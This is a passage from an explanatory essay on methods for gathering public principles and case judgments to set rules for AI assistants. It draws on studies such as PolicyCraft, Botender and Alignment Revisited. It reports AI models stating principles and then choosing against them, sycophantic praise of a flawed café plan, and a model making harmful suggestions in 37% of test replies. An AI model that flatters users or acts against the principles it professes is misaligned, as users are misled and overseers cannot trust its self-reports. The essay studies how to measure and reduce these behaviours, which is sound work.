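| Policies written | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Policies with majority support | 14 (74%) | 7 (23%) | 8 (73%) | 7 (37%) |

In the second course, the group with cases had a higher success rate mainly because it wrote fewer unsuccessful policies. It produced only one more successful policy than the other group. There were only four groups, and a few persuasive students could have changed the result in any of them. The groups with cases also had AI assistants to help them draft policies, so the cases may not explain all of the difference. Students who used cases did find it easier to understand why others disagreed. But their policies were longer and more detailed, and instructors and outside raters thought they might be too comprehensive to use without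 changes.

A successor, *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025), tests rules for AI behaviour more directly. It let members of six communities on the chat platform Discord write instructions for a shared bot. The software generated situations that might expose a problem with an instruction and showed how the bot would respond. Over five days, the communities put 69 instructions into use. Members of one community hesitated to approve a joke "gaslighting bot" after seeing that its responses dismissed people's feelings. In another, some members were wary of an instruction that mentioned religion, but the examples reassured them and they approved it.

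Participants made 59% of their edits to address specific cases and 37% to address general issues. This doesn't show that the software made people think more about cases, because students in the PolicyCraft study whose software had no features for cases still attributed 53% of their changes to specific cases. Better evidence is that people changed their minds about whether to approve an instruction once they saw what it did. The communities were small and their members mostly knew each other, and strangers might find it harder to agree.

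Developers can also work in the opposite direction, deriving case judgments from general answers. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turns survey answers about values from 92 countries into synthetic preference data. This could help models reflect people whom developers rarely hire as raters. But the respondents never saw the synthetic cases, so the data can't show whether they would have chosen in line with their general answers. A team could test this by asking a few hundred people in several of the countries to judge a sample of the cases.

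### A procedure for a team

A team could combine the strengths of these methods as follows:

1. Specify the system, including what it can do, who controls it and when it arrives, and decide which rule the answers will influence.
2. Ask the same people a general question and several cases in random order, with some cases repeated to measure noise.
3. Show people where their answers conflict, along with the relevant facts.
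4. Let them change the principle, change the judgment, or keep both and explain why.
5. Train or instruct a model accordingly, and test how it behaves.
6. Ask again after people have used it.
7. Publish the principles, the cases and the conflicts that remain.

The third and fourth steps borrow from reflective equilibrium. For example, suppose that 800 of 1,000 people say an assistant should tell unwelcome truths, but 360 of those 800 prefer the reply that praises the bad café plan. The initial gap is 45%.

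The team shows a random half of the 360 their two answers side by side and asks the other half both questions again. In the half that sees the conflict, 120 of 180 people resolve it and 60 keep both answers. Some of the 120 withdraw their choice of the flattering reply, and others amend the principle, perhaps to "unless I have asked only for encouragement". In the other half, 30 people give consistent answers the second time. Seeing the conflict therefore led about 90 of the 180, or half, to resolve it when they otherwise wouldn't have. If all 360 had seen the conflict, about 120 of the 800 would still have one, so the team would publish a remaining gap of 15%.

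The team should read that number alongside the explanations, because some of the 120 may think honesty is a good rule with exceptions they can't define, and others may not have cared enough to reconsider. The team shouldn't try to get the gap down to zero, because that would give people an incentive to hide real conflicts in their own views.

When the team asks again after a month of use, it should, unlike PRISM-X, have people write down what they want before showing them their old answers. A comparison group that kept the previous version of the assistant also helps. Without one, the team can't tell whether people changed their minds because of the new rule or something else that happened that month.

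### Checking the model as well as the people

A model can also endorse a principle and then choose against it. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested this with 23 general questions, each in ten different phrasings, and compared the answers with the model's choices in specific situations. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. They then had the model fill in "she" or "he" in a sentence about a nurse or an engineer. They measured the gap as

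deviation = | share of choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an average deviation of 0.37, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.36. A model that always endorsed a principle but followed it in 63% of situations would have a deviation of 0.37.

Some of these deviations may be reasonable. Being willing to sacrifice one person to save five doesn't commit a model to sacrificing two. One of the general questions was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, which concerns human behaviour rather than the model's principles. Developers have also released much more capable models since then. But the study shows why a team shouldn't rely on a model's own description of its principles.

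Gu and colleagues also recommend starting a new conversation for each question, because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier responses. A developer who asks a model whether it is honest and then tests its honesty in the same chat may get an overly favourable result.

For the café rule, the team could write 200 new business plans with serious flaws and count how often the model points them out. If it does so for 180 of them, the success rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The plans should vary in how nervous or proud the user sounds, since flattery is most likely in those situations. The participants who helped write the rule should also judge a sample of the replies, because a model can mention the rent in a way they never intended.

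Bell and colleagues did part of this when they trained two small models on the constitutions they had compared. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, the model trained on the combined constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its responses, compared with 37% for the other model. The two models scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias, so a team that relied on those tests would have concluded that the choice of principles hardly mattered.

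### What the procedure costs

Choosing between two replies takes seconds, while an interview about values takes 15 minutes and the Discord communities spent five days on their bots. People also drop out when a study has repeated sessions. Of the 1,410 participants in the study about kidney patients, only 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. Those who stay may be unusually patient or interested, so the team should check whether their first answers resembled those of the people who left.

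A more serious problem is pressure to appear consistent. People who see that two of their answers conflict may change one just to remove the contradiction. The team can test for this by randomly varying which answer people can edit first. If people mostly change whichever answer comes first, they are removing the contradiction rather than reconsidering their views. Offering "I stand by both answers" as a normal option should reduce the pressure, and so should waiting a few days before asking people to revise.

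People who have been through this process also no longer represent the public, most of whom have never thought about the conflict. Their revised answers may be a better basis for a rule, but users who haven't had the same discussion may still dislike the result. The team can estimate how many would dislike it by showing a new sample of users the finished rule and some of the model's replies.

Finally, whoever chooses the cases decides which conflicts people see. A company that profits from long conversations has little reason to ask users like Maya whether they approve of how they spend their evenings. Outside researchers or users should be able to add their own cases, and the company should publish any cases it leaves out.
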